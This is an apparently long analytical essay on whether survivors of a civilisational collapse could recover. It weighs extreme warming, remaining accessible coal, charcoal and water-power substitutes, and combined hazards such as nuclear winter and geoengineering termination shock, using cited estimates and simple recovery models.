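An ice age is a poor guide to a hot climate because a hotter world would have more carbon dioxide for plants and would be wetter overall, although some regions would dry out. The UC Davis news item *Cold Planet Stopped Agriculture From Developing*, about the 2001 paper, reports that the researchers considered global cooling a bigger problem for human survival than warming.

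Richerson and colleagues' argument also depends on how fast the climate changes. They set aside the slow advance and retreat of the glaciers as "not directly relevant" to the origin of farming, because people can adjust to changes that slow. The long cooling after a warm peak would be even slower. If 3°C of warming disappeared over 9,000 years, the temperature would fall by about 0.03°C a century, too slowly for farmers to notice.

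The first few centuries would be harder. Clark and colleagues expect much of the warming to happen then, whereas the warming at the end of the last ice age took nearly 8,000 years. Ice sheets would be melting and the Atlantic circulation might be weakening, so a region that suited wheat in one century might not suit it in the next. Survivors of a collapse during this period would have to adapt to these changes when they had the fewest resources. But a delay of a few centuries is much less dangerous than one of 100,000 years.

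It's less certain that the weather would be steady after that. Global temperature can change smoothly over the long term even if the weather differs greatly from one year to the next. The model that Kaufhold and colleagues used can simulate such long periods partly because it leaves out the weather. It can therefore show that the average climate would change slowly, but not that monsoons would arrive on time.

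Unlike the first farmers, survivors also would not need to spend two thousand years domesticating wheat, rice and potatoes, as long as someone kept sowing them. Rodriguez notes that survivors who lost their crops could look for seeds in the world's seed vaults. Seeds do not stay alive for 10,000 years, so the vaults would help only if some people could start farming again fairly soon.

People could also move. Farmers already grow barley on the Tibetan plateau and millet on the edge of the Sahara, so between them, crops can grow in a wide range of temperatures. Kemp cites research suggesting that people have long concentrated in places with an average annual temperature of about 13°C. If local temperatures rose by 7 to 10°C, places that now average 3 to 6°C would reach that level, many of them in Canada, Scandinavia and Russia. Farmers could also move uphill. Air cools by roughly 6.5°C for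 each kilometre of altitude, so moving up about 1,150 metres would offset 7.5°C of local warming.

Some cool land is poor farmland. Glaciers scraped the soil off much of northern Canada, mountain fields are small and steep, and northern winter days would stay short even in a warmer climate. In the simulations by Kaufhold and colleagues, plants grow more in most of the world even after the largest release, but this growth includes forests and wild grasses, which people can't live on. These limits would greatly reduce the number of people the Earth could feed, though not obviously to zero.

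### MacAskill and Kemp

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers warming of seven to ten degrees, in a passage that Schliesser (2022) quotes at length in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*. MacAskill admits that nobody knows what a world more than seven degrees warmer would be like, since most research covers warming of less than five degrees. He expects enormous harm in the tropics but writes that "it's hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". He argues that temperate farming would suffer less, frozen land would thaw, and richer countries could protect themselves from the heat.

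Luke Kemp disagrees. *Climate Endgame* (2022), of which he was lead author, called for research on extreme climates, mass deaths, fragile societies, and how climate change interacts with other threats. In his 2023 chapter, Kemp objects that MacAskill replaced the question of whether warming could cause collapse with the easier question of whether it would make large-scale farming impossible. A society can collapse while its land is still fertile. The Maya city of Caracol came through one drought with little sign of breakdown but entered a lasting crisis during a similar one, when it was also suffering from war and inequality.

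Kemp is right about the causes of collapse, because the amount of farmland alone does not determine whether states survive. But MacAskill's "easier" question is close to the right one for recovery, when the collapse has already happened, perhaps because of a war or a plague, and survivors need somewhere to grow food. If they can farm, the climate is not an absolute barrier to rebuilding.

MacAskill's argument is also weaker after a collapse because it relies partly on richer countries adapting, and collapsed societies would have no air conditioning, crop-breeding institutes or food imports. His points about geography still hold. Thawed land would still be there, although people would have to reach it on foot and clear it by hand.

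Of the assessments Kemp reviews, he finds the most pessimistic, by the writer Mark Lynas, the most convincing. Lynas thinks that 4°C of warming could threaten a global collapse and that 5 to 6°C or more could lead to human extinction. He relies on past mass extinctions, and Kemp adds a 2021 analysis which found that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause another. But many species could die out without humans being among them. Humans live in deserts and on tundra, eat almost anything and can store food, though they also depend on a handful of crops that could fail in many places at once. Kemp's own answer on extinction is that "we do not know", which is a fair summary of the evidence on warming above about 5°C. That evidence doesn't justify confidence that some refuge would survive, but it gives no specific reason to think that none would.

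### How much warming would survivors face?

A collapse would shut down most of the industry that causes warming. Clark and colleagues estimate that people had released about 580 billion tonnes of carbon by 2013 and were adding about 10 billion a year, which would bring the total to roughly 700 billion by now. If industry collapsed this year, temperatures would probably stay for a long time near their present level, about 1.4°C above the pre-industrial average. They might rise a little as industrial pollution that reflects sunlight cleared from the air. More than 8 billion people live in that climate today, so it could hardly prevent farming.

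Projections based on countries' existing policies mostly put warming between 2.5 and 3°C by 2100. In a *Nature* survey of IPCC authors that Kemp cites, over 60 percent expected at least 3°C. He considers the highest emissions pathway increasingly unlikely because renewable energy has become cheap, but warns that the climate could respond more strongly than expected. Warming of 3°C would do great damage, especially in hot and poor countries, but it would leave large temperate regions where people could farm. A shortage of suitable land therefore would not easily explain a permanent collapse.

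Industrial civilisation would have to survive for a long time before it collapsed to cause seven to ten degrees of warming. At 10 billion tonnes a year, total emissions would take more than four centuries to reach 5,000 billion tonnes, and even that total produced a peak of only 6.4°C in simulations by Kaufhold and colleagues. By then, people would also have burnt much of the coal that survivors might need.

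Extreme warming could come sooner if people have underestimated how sensitive the climate is. Kemp cites a simple model in which a high concentration of carbon dioxide breaks up the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean, adding about 8°C to the warming that had already occurred. One simple model is weak evidence that this will happen, but it is a reason not to treat 3°C as an upper limit.

Human efforts to cool the planet could also make a collapse worse. Governments might spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to offset warming, but the cooling would last only while aircraft kept replacing the particles. If a war or pandemic ended the flights, decades of postponed warming could occur within a few years. Survivors would then face rapid change as well as heat, which is closer to the conditions that Richerson and colleagues think prevented farming.

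MacAskill puts the chance that a breakdown in international cooperation obstructs the move away from fossil fuels at about one in three, and gives similar odds for technological stagnation. Schliesser objects that he treats these risks as independent, when a world war could cause both. The chance of both would be about one in nine if they were independent, but about one in three if they always occurred together. The most dangerous futures, in which emissions stay high while countries are fighting, could therefore be up to three times as likely as they would be if the risks were independent.

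### What would show that no refuge remained?

To show that a hot climate had left no refuge, researchers would need evidence about the coolest farmable places, not just a high global average temperature. These places include highlands, southern coasts and land near the Arctic.

Heat could make a place unusable by killing people directly. The danger depends on the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity and is the lowest temperature that evaporating water can produce. People cool themselves by sweating, so at a wet-bulb temperature of about 35°C even a healthy person resting in the shade would eventually overheat. People doing farm work would be in danger well below that. A region that exceeded the limit for a few days each summer might still be habitable if people could shelter in caves or cellars, or move uphill for the season. Heat would make a region uninhabitable only if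 it were too frequent or too widespread to avoid.

Crops could fail at temperatures people can still tolerate. A few very hot days during flowering can leave grain plants with little or no seed, even if the rest of the season is mild. A useful study would test whether people with hand tools could feed themselves from any mix of crops, each planted at the best time of year for it. It would have to cover runs of bad years as well as averages, since two failures in a row can empty a village that does well in most decades. Studies of modern yields would not be enough, because modern farmers have irrigation, fertiliser and weather forecasts, and because a 50 percent drop in the wheat harvest is weak evidence about sorghum or cassava.

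These failures would also have to last. Closing every refuge for 50 years would probably cause extinction or leave a very small population, as in a severe nuclear winter. To keep survivors from rebuilding for thousands of years, warming would have to leave them enough wild food to live on but make harvests unreliable everywhere. This is possible because foragers can live where crops fail, and it may have happened during the ice age. But the ice age was cold, dry and erratic, and nobody has shown that a hot climate would have the same effect in Patagonia, Tasmania and northern Canada at once.

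## Could a society industrialise again without easily extracted fossil fuels?

Survivors who could grow enough food would next need fuel, and the first industrial societies ran on coal. Unlike the other three hazards, which fade in time, the loss of fuel is effectively permanent. According to Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, people use fossil fuels about a million times faster than the Earth makes them. Replacing two years' use would therefore take about as long as the genus *Homo* has existed.

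In the simple model of waiting and recovery, depletion lowers the recovery rate *r*, possibly to zero. It doesn't add to the waiting time *W*, because waiting wouldn't restore the fuel. Coal still in the ground doesn't decay, which helps survivors. Most seams that people could reach today would still be there after a wait of thousands of years, when the books and machines had gone.

### From Hoyle to Dartnell

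In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), the astronomer Fred Hoyle rejected the idea that another intelligent species could take over if humans failed. "With coal gone, oil gone, high-grade metallic ores gone", he wrote, no species, however competent, could climb from primitive conditions to advanced technology. He called this "a one-shot affair". Today in Science History reproduces the passage in its *One-Shot Quotes*.

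Hoyle assumed that the fuels and ores would soon run out and that nothing could replace them. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist and author of *The Knowledge*, a popular guide to rebuilding civilisation, examined the second assumption in a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which asked whether a society could industrialise with no fossil fuels at all. His answer, quoted in Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?*, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

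Dartnell later told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that his essay had assumed that coal was unavailable. It applied to a collapse one or two centuries from now, or to survivors who lived too far from an open-cast mine. He expects that people rebuilding today would struggle to find oil but would have plenty of coal near the surface. The essay is easy to mistake for a claim about the present, and Dartnell partly invited that reading by ending with a warning that we "might have scuppered the chances" of any society that follows ours. Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016) reposts the end of the essay under a title that replaces its "maybe" with "cannot".

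### What coal did the first time

Coal mattered most as a source of heat. People need high temperatures to smelt metal, melt glass, fire bricks and make cement, and for most of history they got them by burning wood. British woodsmen coppiced their trees, cutting them to a stump and harvesting the new shoots every five to fifteen years. This gave a steady supply of wood but took up land that a growing population also needed for food. By the Elizabethan age, people had cleared the forests near towns and the price of wood was rising. Britain increasingly turned to coal, which provided more heat without taking much land from farmers.

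Coal later powered machines as well. The first commercial steam engine, in 1712, burnt coal to pump water out of a coal mine so that miners could reach more coal. Early engines wasted nearly all their fuel, which was tolerable at a coal mine, where fuel was cheap. Dartnell wonders whether a society without cheap coal would have had the chance to test and improve such wasteful prototypes.

A fuel shortage would do more damage to a society that had also lost its technical knowledge and had to reinvent the engine. Survivors with good drawings could skip the worst designs, although they would still need to machine metal accurately enough to build a better one. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, quotes Dartnell's caveat that his alternatives to coal all assume people can build efficient turbines and engines, and that this knowledge might be lost.

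### How much coal is left?

India's Ministry of Coal (2024) reproduces an estimate of world coal reserves that adds up to about 1,074 billion tonnes. The International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) reports that production stayed close to its record in 2025, at 9.1 billion tonnes. At that rate, the reserves would last about 118 years. The reserve estimate is several years old, so the current figure would be a little lower.

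The amount of coal near the surface matters more to survivors than the total amount. Rodriguez argues for optimism by citing one mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, the largest in the world. In 2018 it produced about 100 million tons from an open pit, twice Great Britain's output in 1850, a century into the industrial revolution.

The mine's output has fallen since then. Shaffer, Johnston and Kinney (2026), in the US Geological Survey report *Coal Beneath Federal Lands in the United States*, put its 2024 output at 59.8 million short tons (a short ton is 907 kilograms) and its remaining reserves at 1.3 billion. The surrounding Powder River Basin, in parts of Wyoming and Montana, holds much more coal. The national surface figure in this table comes from the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2024*. The last column divides each amount by Britain's 1850 coal output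 of roughly 50 million tons and ignores the small differences between kinds of ton.

| Coal | Billion short tons | Years at Britain's 1850 output |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves at North Antelope Rochelle | 1.3 | 26 |
| Recoverable surface coal in the United States | 104.6 | about 2,100 |
| Federal coal less than 500 feet down in the Powder River Basin | 180.9 | about 3,600 |

The last two rows overlap and use different definitions, so they shouldn't be added. The basin's figure is larger than the national one because Shaffer and colleagues count available resources, which include much coal that the EIA leaves out. Hoyle's phrase "coal gone" describes the present poorly on either measure.

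American surface coal is unevenly spread. Montana alone has more than a third of the recoverable total, while some states have none. According to Dartnell, China and Russia also have a lot of shallow coal. The IEA forecasts that Australia, one of the likelier refuges after a nuclear war, will produce about 452 million tonnes of coal in 2026, roughly nine times what Britain produced in 1850.

### Could people dig it by hand?

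Rodriguez argues that people can get at coal in a surface mine "without particularly advanced technology", but this is only partly true of the mine she chose. Its output in 2018 depended heavily on draglines, enormous cranes that strip away the rock by dragging a bucket across the ground, and on electric shovels that load the coal. British miners in 1850 mostly used picks and muscle, so the comparison is better evidence of how much coal there is than of how fast survivors could dig it.

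How much coal a person could uncover by digging depends on the thickness of the seam and the depth of rock above it. The table shows the amount uncovered per day of digging, not counting the work of cutting the coal. It is based on a generous estimate that one person can shift 5 cubic metres of soil and soft rock a day, and on a coal density of 1.3 tonnes per cubic metre.

| Seam thickness | Rock above it | Coal uncovered per day of digging |
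|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 20 metres | 6.5 tonnes |
| 1 metre | 20 metres | 325 kilograms |
| 0.76 metres (2.5 feet) | 152 metres (500 feet) | about 33 kilograms |

The bottom row shows the worst coal that could qualify for the Powder River Basin estimate. Nobody would dig a pit that deep by hand for 33 kilograms of coal a day, when they could probably get more heat by cutting firewood. But some seams in the basin are very thick. A photograph in the report by Shaffer and colleagues shows one that rises above the mining shovel working on it.

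Hand miners could also tunnel into a seam where it was exposed in a hillside or the wall of an abandoned pit, instead of stripping off all the rock above it, as long as they could prop up the roof and drain the water. Old pits would save them some digging, though many would flood and their sides would slump.

The type of coal matters too. Blast furnaces need a strong, porous fuel that lets hot gas rise through the ore. This is usually coke, made by baking certain kinds of bituminous coal. Coal from the Powder River Basin is a lower grade and doesn't make good coke. Shaffer and colleagues list three mines on federal land that produce metallurgical coal, the kind used for coke, and all three are underground. Survivors in Wyoming could heat boilers and brick kilns with local coal for centuries but might still need charcoal to smelt iron. Survivors in Australia would be better placed, because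 much of the country's coking coal comes from open pits in Queensland.

### Why the reserves keep shrinking

Coal reserves can fall without anyone burning the coal. Britain's reported proved recoverable coal fell from 45 billion tons in 1980 to 0.22 billion in 2004, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Coal reserves*. Britain would have had to mine about 1.9 billion tons a year to account for this drop, nearly 40 times its output in 1850. Almost all of that coal is still underground but no longer counts as a reserve.

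The same thing has happened worldwide, on a smaller scale. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, found that estimates of total coal reserves had fallen by two-thirds over two decades. The number of years reserves would last at current production fell from more than 300 to less than 100. Prices doubled over roughly the same period, which should have made more coal worth mining. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi attribute the fall partly to mining and partly to better geological data, stricter definitions and less double-counting.

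Mechanisation has also reduced estimates of coal reserves. Large machines work best in thick, regular seams, so many seams that need a lot of manual labour no longer count as reserves. Modern mining methods contributed to a 90 percent cut in Germany's estimate. Some of this excluded coal may still suit survivors with picks and cheap labour, provided that it isn't too deep.

EIA's *U.S. Coal Reserves* (2025) estimates that only about 53 percent of the country's known minable coal may be accessible, because of property rights, competing land uses, and physical and environmental restrictions. Survivors could reach more of it by ignoring property lines and sulphur limits, but physical obstacles such as lakes would remain.

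The world total of a trillion tonnes is also biased in the other direction, because it includes coal that survivors could not reach. About 69 percent of the known minable coal in the United States requires underground mining, much of it with pumps, ventilation and powered machinery. Since the total also leaves out some coal that survivors could reach, it is a poor measure of *easily extracted* fuel.

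Many climate scenarios assumed that people would burn several times today's coal reserves by 2100. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi think this is implausible because so much of the coal is too costly to mine. If they are right, more coal will stay in the ground than those scenarios assumed, but people will still mine the cheapest and shallowest coal first.

### Replacing coal with wood

People made iron with charcoal long before they used coal. They made the charcoal by heating wood with very little air until mostly carbon was left. Rodriguez says charcoal burns hotter than coal and pollutes less, and thinks coal replaced it mainly because coal was easier to get.

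Brazil still makes iron on an industrial scale by turning fast-growing eucalyptus into charcoal for blast furnaces, according to Dartnell's account, summarised in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015). So coal is not chemically necessary for making iron in bulk. But Brazil has lorries, chainsaws and modern tree breeding, so its success is weaker evidence that a society with axes and oxen could do the same.

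The harder question is whether there would be enough wood. The following calculation estimates how much woodland could have replaced the coal Britain produced in 1850. It assumes that:

- Britain burnt all 50 million tonnes at home, and wood would have had to supply the same amount of heat;
- a hectare of coppice supplies as much energy each year as 5 to 10 tonnes of coal, which is Dartnell's figure;
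- woodsmen cut no more each year than grows back;
- Great Britain covers 20.9 million hectares.

At 5 to 10 tonnes per hectare, 50 million tonnes would require 5 to 10 million hectares, or between a quarter and a half of the island.

| Case | Woodland needed (million hectares) | Share of Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| High yield (10 tonnes of coal per hectare) | 5 | 24% |
| Low yield (5 tonnes per hectare) | 10 | 48% |
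| Low yield, with half the energy lost in making charcoal | 20 | 96% |
| Willow or miscanthus, at four times the usual yield | 1.25–2.5 | 6–12% |

The bottom row uses Dartnell's estimate for fast-growing plants, which looks optimistic for farmers without modern varieties. The row above it is too pessimistic in one respect, because only some uses require charcoal, while brick kilns and boilers can burn ordinary wood.

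Britain could not have given up half its land for fuel in 1850, because the island also had to feed about 21 million people. Survivors of a collapse would have far more land per person. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that forests would grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest today, and 10 million hectares is about 0.25% of that.

Survivors would still have to bring the wood to the furnace. A coal mine produces a lot of energy in one place, while a forest yielding the same energy would cover thousands of square kilometres. An ox cart can't carry firewood very far before the journey costs more than the wood is worth. Floating logs down rivers would help. Dartnell thinks such a society would do best in parts of Scandinavia or Canada with large forests and fast streams, but trees grow slowly in the north, so the yields he assumes may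 be too high there.

Wood would also become scarce again as the population grew. Replacing all the coal the world mines today would take 0.9 to 1.8 billion hectares of coppice, equal to 22 to 44 percent of the world's forest area. Wood could therefore plausibly support a country like early industrial Britain, which would be enough to count as recovery, but not today's world economy.

### Power from water and wind, metal from ruins

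Survivors could drive machines with wind and water instead of burning fuel. Windmills and waterwheels are much older than steam engines, and Rodriguez notes that Song-dynasty China had water-powered textile machinery. Dartnell imagines people attaching generators to medieval-style mills, which would be fairly simple for anyone who knew how magnets and copper wire produce a current. He also pictures a society with electric trains and trams that mostly skips the combustion engine, in an extract from his essay in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015).

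Advanced Science News' *Would a fossil fuel free industrial revolution have been possible?* points out that by the late 1800s, waterwheels and windmills could generate electricity and some early cars ran on lead-acid batteries. But the people who built these devices already lived in a coal-burning economy, so this is not an example of industrialisation without coal.

Rodriguez reports that researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If a tonne of coal contains 27 gigajoules, that equals the heat from about 7 tonnes, roughly what one hectare of coppice provides in a year. To do as much mechanical work, however, a steam engine that converted 5 percent of its fuel into motion would need about 130 tonnes of coal. Wind and water can therefore replace early steam engines well, but they are a poor source of heat for furnaces.

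Do the Math takes the sceptical side, pointing out that no one has ever built a major hydroelectric dam, a wind turbine or a solar panel without relying mainly on fossil fuels. That is true, but nobody had much reason to try while those fuels were cheap. Do the Math also overstates the difficulty of using electricity for industrial heat. It argues that a heating coil would melt before the steel did, but steelworks already melt more than a hundred tonnes of scrap at a time with electric arcs from graphite rods. Arc furnaces need a large, reliable electricity supply, so they would help at a later stage of recovery, after people had used charcoal to make the first tools and turbines.

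Modern solar panels would be little help in the long run. Lall gives Dartnell's estimate that their output falls by about 1 percent a year, so they would lose half of it in about 70 years. Making new ones requires extremely pure silicon, and a society able to produce that would already have plenty of energy. Mirrors are much easier to make and can concentrate sunlight to boil water for a turbine, but it is difficult to reach the temperature of a blast furnace with them.

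Hoyle's point about metal ores is weaker than his point about fuel, because iron can be reused after it is mined, while coal is gone once it is burned. Dartnell argues that the steel frame of a ruined skyscraper would still be useful a thousand years later, because even badly rusted metal is a rich ore. Scrap in good condition would only need melting or forging, which takes much less energy than smelting ore. Rodriguez describes a machinist in the 1980s who built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same.

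Some other materials have become harder to find, but they have substitutes too. Industry needs sulphur to make sulphuric acid, and people have already taken most of the sulphur from easily accessible volcanic deposits. Survivors could get it from pyrite, a common mineral, though the chemistry is fairly difficult. Oil is a raw material for many chemicals as well as a fuel. People could make methanol, acetone, turpentine and pitch by baking wood in a sealed container and collecting the vapours, though in much smaller amounts than an oil refinery produces.

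### Should anyone buy coal mines to keep them for survivors?

William MacAskill's argument about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* takes remaining fossil fuels into account. At a conference, he suggested that donors might buy a coal mine and leave the coal in the ground, which would reduce emissions and save fuel for people rebuilding after a disaster. A researcher then spent about 50 hours investigating the idea, spoke to more than ten experts and published the results in *Should we buy coal mines?*

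Buying coal mines to keep the coal in the ground seems mostly impractical. An economist found a mine for sale at $7.8 million, but a buyer would also have to pay to restore the land and compensate the coal's owner for lost royalties, bringing the total above $100 million. A 20-year lease on the North Antelope Rochelle mine would cost more than $6 billion. Under American law, leaseholders on federal land also lose their leases if they don't mine, and Australian states could refuse to sell to environmentalists.

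One person replied that donors should instead buy unprofitable deposits, at $10 million to $100 million for a billion tonnes, and delay mining indefinitely while filing the right paperwork. The researcher objected that buying such coal would achieve little because nobody was likely to mine it anyway. This is a good reason not to spend the money, and it also means that unprofitable coal may stay in the ground for survivors without anyone paying to protect it.

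Another reply estimated how much buying coal would improve the chance of recovery. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The chance that civilisation collapses in the relevant period is 2 percent.
2. After a collapse, the chance that industry never returns is 5 percent. Together, these give a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collapse without recovery.
3. Doubling the fossil fuel that is left would remove 5 percent of that risk, or 50 chances in a million.
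4. On current trends, 5 percent of minable coal will stay in the ground. Saving an extra 1 percent of all fossil fuels would therefore be a fifth of a doubling, worth 10 chances in a million. Coal is about half of the relevant fuel, so an extra 1 percent of coal is worth 5.
5. Saving that much coal would cost about $500 billion.

That is one chance in 100 million per billion dollars. The same commenter estimated that ordinary government spending on clean-energy research would be about 20 times as effective, and carefully chosen research about 200 times as effective.

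All of these inputs are guesses, including the 5 percent chance that industry never returns. In the third step, doubling the fuel left to survivors lowers the chance of permanent failure only from 5 percent to 4.75 percent, so the calculation evidently gives other obstacles much more weight than fuel. The fourth step is pessimistic about how much coal will be left, but even 5 percent of today's reserves would be about 54 billion tonnes, enough to match Britain's 1850 output for roughly a thousand years if people could reach it.

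### A slower recovery, or none?

If civilisation collapsed now, the loss of easily extracted fuel would slow recovery but almost certainly not prevent it. Survivors in several parts of the world could still dig shallow coal. Elsewhere, people could smelt with charcoal, power machines with water and take metal from the ruins.

A delay could still be dangerous for a small population. If poor access to fuel tripled the average recovery time from 10,000 to 30,000 years, the chance of recovery would barely change at a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 870,000, but would fall from 58 to 32 percent at 1 in 14,000. Tripling is pessimistic, since Rodriguez's lowest multiplier for resources and equipment halves the speed of recovery, which only doubles the time.

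Another century of burning coal would make it harder to industrialise again, in some places more than others. At the 2025 rate, people would use 910 billion tonnes over that century, or about 85 percent of the reserves in the Ministry of Coal's table. The Asia-Pacific region's reserves would run out in 78 years at the production rate used in that table. The Powder River Basin, by contrast, produced 2.61 billion short tons between 2015 and 2024. Another century at that pace would use about 14 percent of its shallow federal coal, though miners would take the thickest and most accessible seams first. Survivors in much of Asia might then face something close to the world in Dartnell's essay, while people in Montana would still have coal near the surface.

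The world may not keep burning coal that quickly. The IEA's *Global coal demand has reached a plateau* (2025) forecasts a slight fall in demand by 2030 as coal competes with renewables, gas and nuclear power. A faster move away from coal would leave more of it for survivors and reduce the warming they face.

If people eventually used up all the accessible coal, recovery would depend on the route Dartnell thought might work, using wood for heat and wind and water for electricity. Nobody has industrialised that way from scratch. Brazil's example and the woodland calculation suggest that a small industrial society could get enough heat, so Hoyle was too confident in calling it impossible. But we can't tell from them how long people would take to build one, particularly if they had to rediscover the generator first.

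## What happens when hazards combine or collapse repeats?

A society that had burnt all its accessible coal would also have a hotter climate, because the carbon from that coal would be in the air and the sea. Other hazards can also occur together. A large nuclear war could leave both fallout and soot, and people who outlived the soot would still face any warming from before the war. Most research covers one hazard at a time, which could make a collapse look easier to recover from than it would be.

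In the simple model of waiting and recovery, scarce fuel lowers the recovery rate, an unfarmable climate lengthens the wait, and a loss of farmland raises the extinction rate by keeping the population small. The table uses invented inputs. It assumes that recovery takes 10,000 years on average, or 30,000 if fuel is scarce, that the wait is 5,000 years, and that losing farmland doubles the extinction rate.

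| Lasting hazard | Chance of recovery if extinction risk starts at 1 in 870,000 a year | Chance if it starts at 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 58% |
| Scarce fuel | 97% | 32% |
| Less farmland | 98% | 41% |
| 5,000-year wait | 98% | 41% |
| All three | 92% | 9% |

With all three hazards together, the model gives the fragile population a 9 percent chance of recovery. That chance would be about 16 percent if each hazard reduced it by the same proportion as it does alone. The combined effect is larger because a higher extinction rate does more harm when people also have to wait longer and rebuild more slowly. The sturdier population would still probably recover. A combination of hazards can therefore make a collapse effectively unrecoverable even when no single hazard would make failure nearly certain, but mainly for a population that was already in danger.

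### Refuges from cold and refuges from heat

Global warming would offset part of a nuclear winter. In *Anthropocene under dark skies*, Jehn compares expected warming of 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100 with a cooling of about 9°C after an all-out nuclear war. If the two added up, a world that had warmed by 3°C would still be about 6°C colder than before industrialisation. Jehn knew of no research on exactly how they would interact. Farmers who had switched to heat-loving crops might do especially badly in sudden cold.

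The warming would persist after the soot cleared, and Jehn expects it to make restoration harder. Survivors would therefore need either land they could farm in both climates or a way to move from one refuge to another. The refuges from cold are mostly warm places near the sea, while those from extreme heat include highlands, southern coasts and the far north. But much of the north would be frozen while the soot remained, and much of the tropics could become too hot after it cleared.

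New Zealand, Tasmania and Patagonia look promising on both counts. People crowded into so few regions would be more likely to share the same drought or epidemic, but their descendants could resettle the north once it had thawed, even if getting there took several centuries.

Coastal refuges would also depend on the sea, where the two hazards could combine to harm marine life. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic. According to Jehn, a nuclear winter would make it less acidic, raising the ocean's pH by about 0.05 within roughly a year, and the change would reverse as the water warmed again. Marine species would have to cope with both rapid changes. The cold water would also absorb more carbon dioxide, leaving less of the carbonate that shellfish need.

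Some present-day damage could help in a catastrophe. Jehn suggests that surplus nitrogen from modern farming might act as a store of nutrients during a nuclear winter. Overfishing, however, leaves fewer fish for an emergency.

### When a collapse stops the cooling

Warming could also arrive all at once if a collapse interrupted solar geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), these methods could only mask the effects of greenhouse gases.

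*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes such a case, in which a broad coalition of countries has been cooling the planet for decades by putting particles into the stratosphere while emissions continue. A pandemic or nuclear war then leaves every member unable to continue. The remaining particles fall out within about five years, and temperatures rise by around 2°C per decade, ten times as fast as they were rising when the paper came out.

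In the pandemic version, the survivors live in isolated farming regions. They run out of fertiliser and fuel, harvests shrink, and they go back to manual labour. People have lived that way before, so Baum and colleagues expect them to manage if nothing else goes wrong. The rapid warming makes this much harder because farmers can no longer predict the next year's growing conditions. The crop that best suits their land might change every few years, and they may not have seeds for the new one.

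Moving uphill would help farmers only for a while, because they would have to climb roughly 300 metres every decade to stay at the same temperature. Stored grain would help villages through bad years, and regions that still traded could feed one another. Baum and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible worst case, but they call their sketch crude and say the survivors might also rebuild a stronger civilisation.

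A nuclear war would change the order of events, because soot would first cool the planet. Then both the soot and the reflective particles would leave the stratosphere, and survivors would go from severe cold to rapid warming. They would have just adapted their farming to the cold and would have to reverse those changes within a few years.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, think such a sudden stop is much less likely than people tend to assume, mainly because the particles would take time to disappear. About 92 percent would remain after a month, and more than half after eight months. That would give any capable country time to step in with spare aircraft. In the simulated temperatures plotted in SRM360's *Termination shock*, a restart within a few months avoids the rapid warming.

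The spraying would also be cheap. Parker and Irvine assume it would cost $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. The world economy would have to shrink by over 90 percent before the annual cost exceeded 1 percent of the 20 largest economies' remaining output. For comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 percent.

These are good arguments that a recession, a terrorist attack or a regional war would not stop the cooling. They are less reassuring about a global collapse, which Parker and Irvine accept could stop it. After such a collapse, the main problems would be refining jet fuel, repairing aircraft and persuading crews to fly while their families were going hungry, rather than finding the money.

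Parker and Irvine add that a collapse would also interrupt farming and healthcare, so geoengineering is not unique in making a disaster worse. Without tractors and hospitals, people would be in roughly the same position as their ancestors. But if they also lost the reflective particles, they would have to farm in a climate that is changing faster than it probably did for any of those ancestors.

The fastest warming would not last long, though. Parker and Irvine cite simulations in which about half of the eventual warming occurs within a decade and three-quarters within a century. If the particles had been offsetting 3°C of warming, temperatures would rise by about 1.5°C in the first decade and another 0.75°C over the next ninety years. The rapid phase could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. Any survivors would then face a hot but slowly changing climate, which would be much less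 of an obstacle to farming than rapid warming.

The severity of the rebound depends on how much warming the particles were masking. Parker and Irvine estimate that stopping suddenly would be fairly safe if the particles were providing only a few tenths of a degree of cooling. Baum and colleagues reduce the decision about geoengineering to comparing two risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unmasked climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently ending civilisation. If there is a 2 percent chance of a global collapse, and a sudden rebound would turn one in ten of those collapses from temporary to permanent, geoengineering adds a risk of 2 in 1,000. By this measure it would do more harm than good, even if it improved life in every future without a collapse.

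### The fruit-picking argument

If a rebuilt civilisation collapsed again, people would have to start over with even less. Some people who think about humanity's long-term prospects worry that each attempt would be harder than the last. They compare civilisation to people who live on the apples of a very tall tree. They eat the lowest apples first and build longer ladders to reach the rest. If they lose their ladders, they have to start again with short ones after the low apples are gone.

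Coal is the most obvious example of an easily obtained resource, but the argument also covers metals, phosphorus and fertile soil. Using metals scatters them without destroying them. If each round of recycling lost 5 percent of the metal, about half would be gone after 13 rounds.

The formula that goes with this argument gives the chance that a civilisation gets through its most dangerous period without collapsing:

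P(success) = (1 − *r*)^*N*.

Here *r* is the yearly risk of collapse, not the recovery rate, and *N* is the number of years between inventing weapons that could destroy civilisation and becoming safe from them, for example by settling other planets. If *r* is 0.1 percent and *N* is 120, the chance of reaching safety without a collapse is 0.999¹²⁰, or 89 percent.

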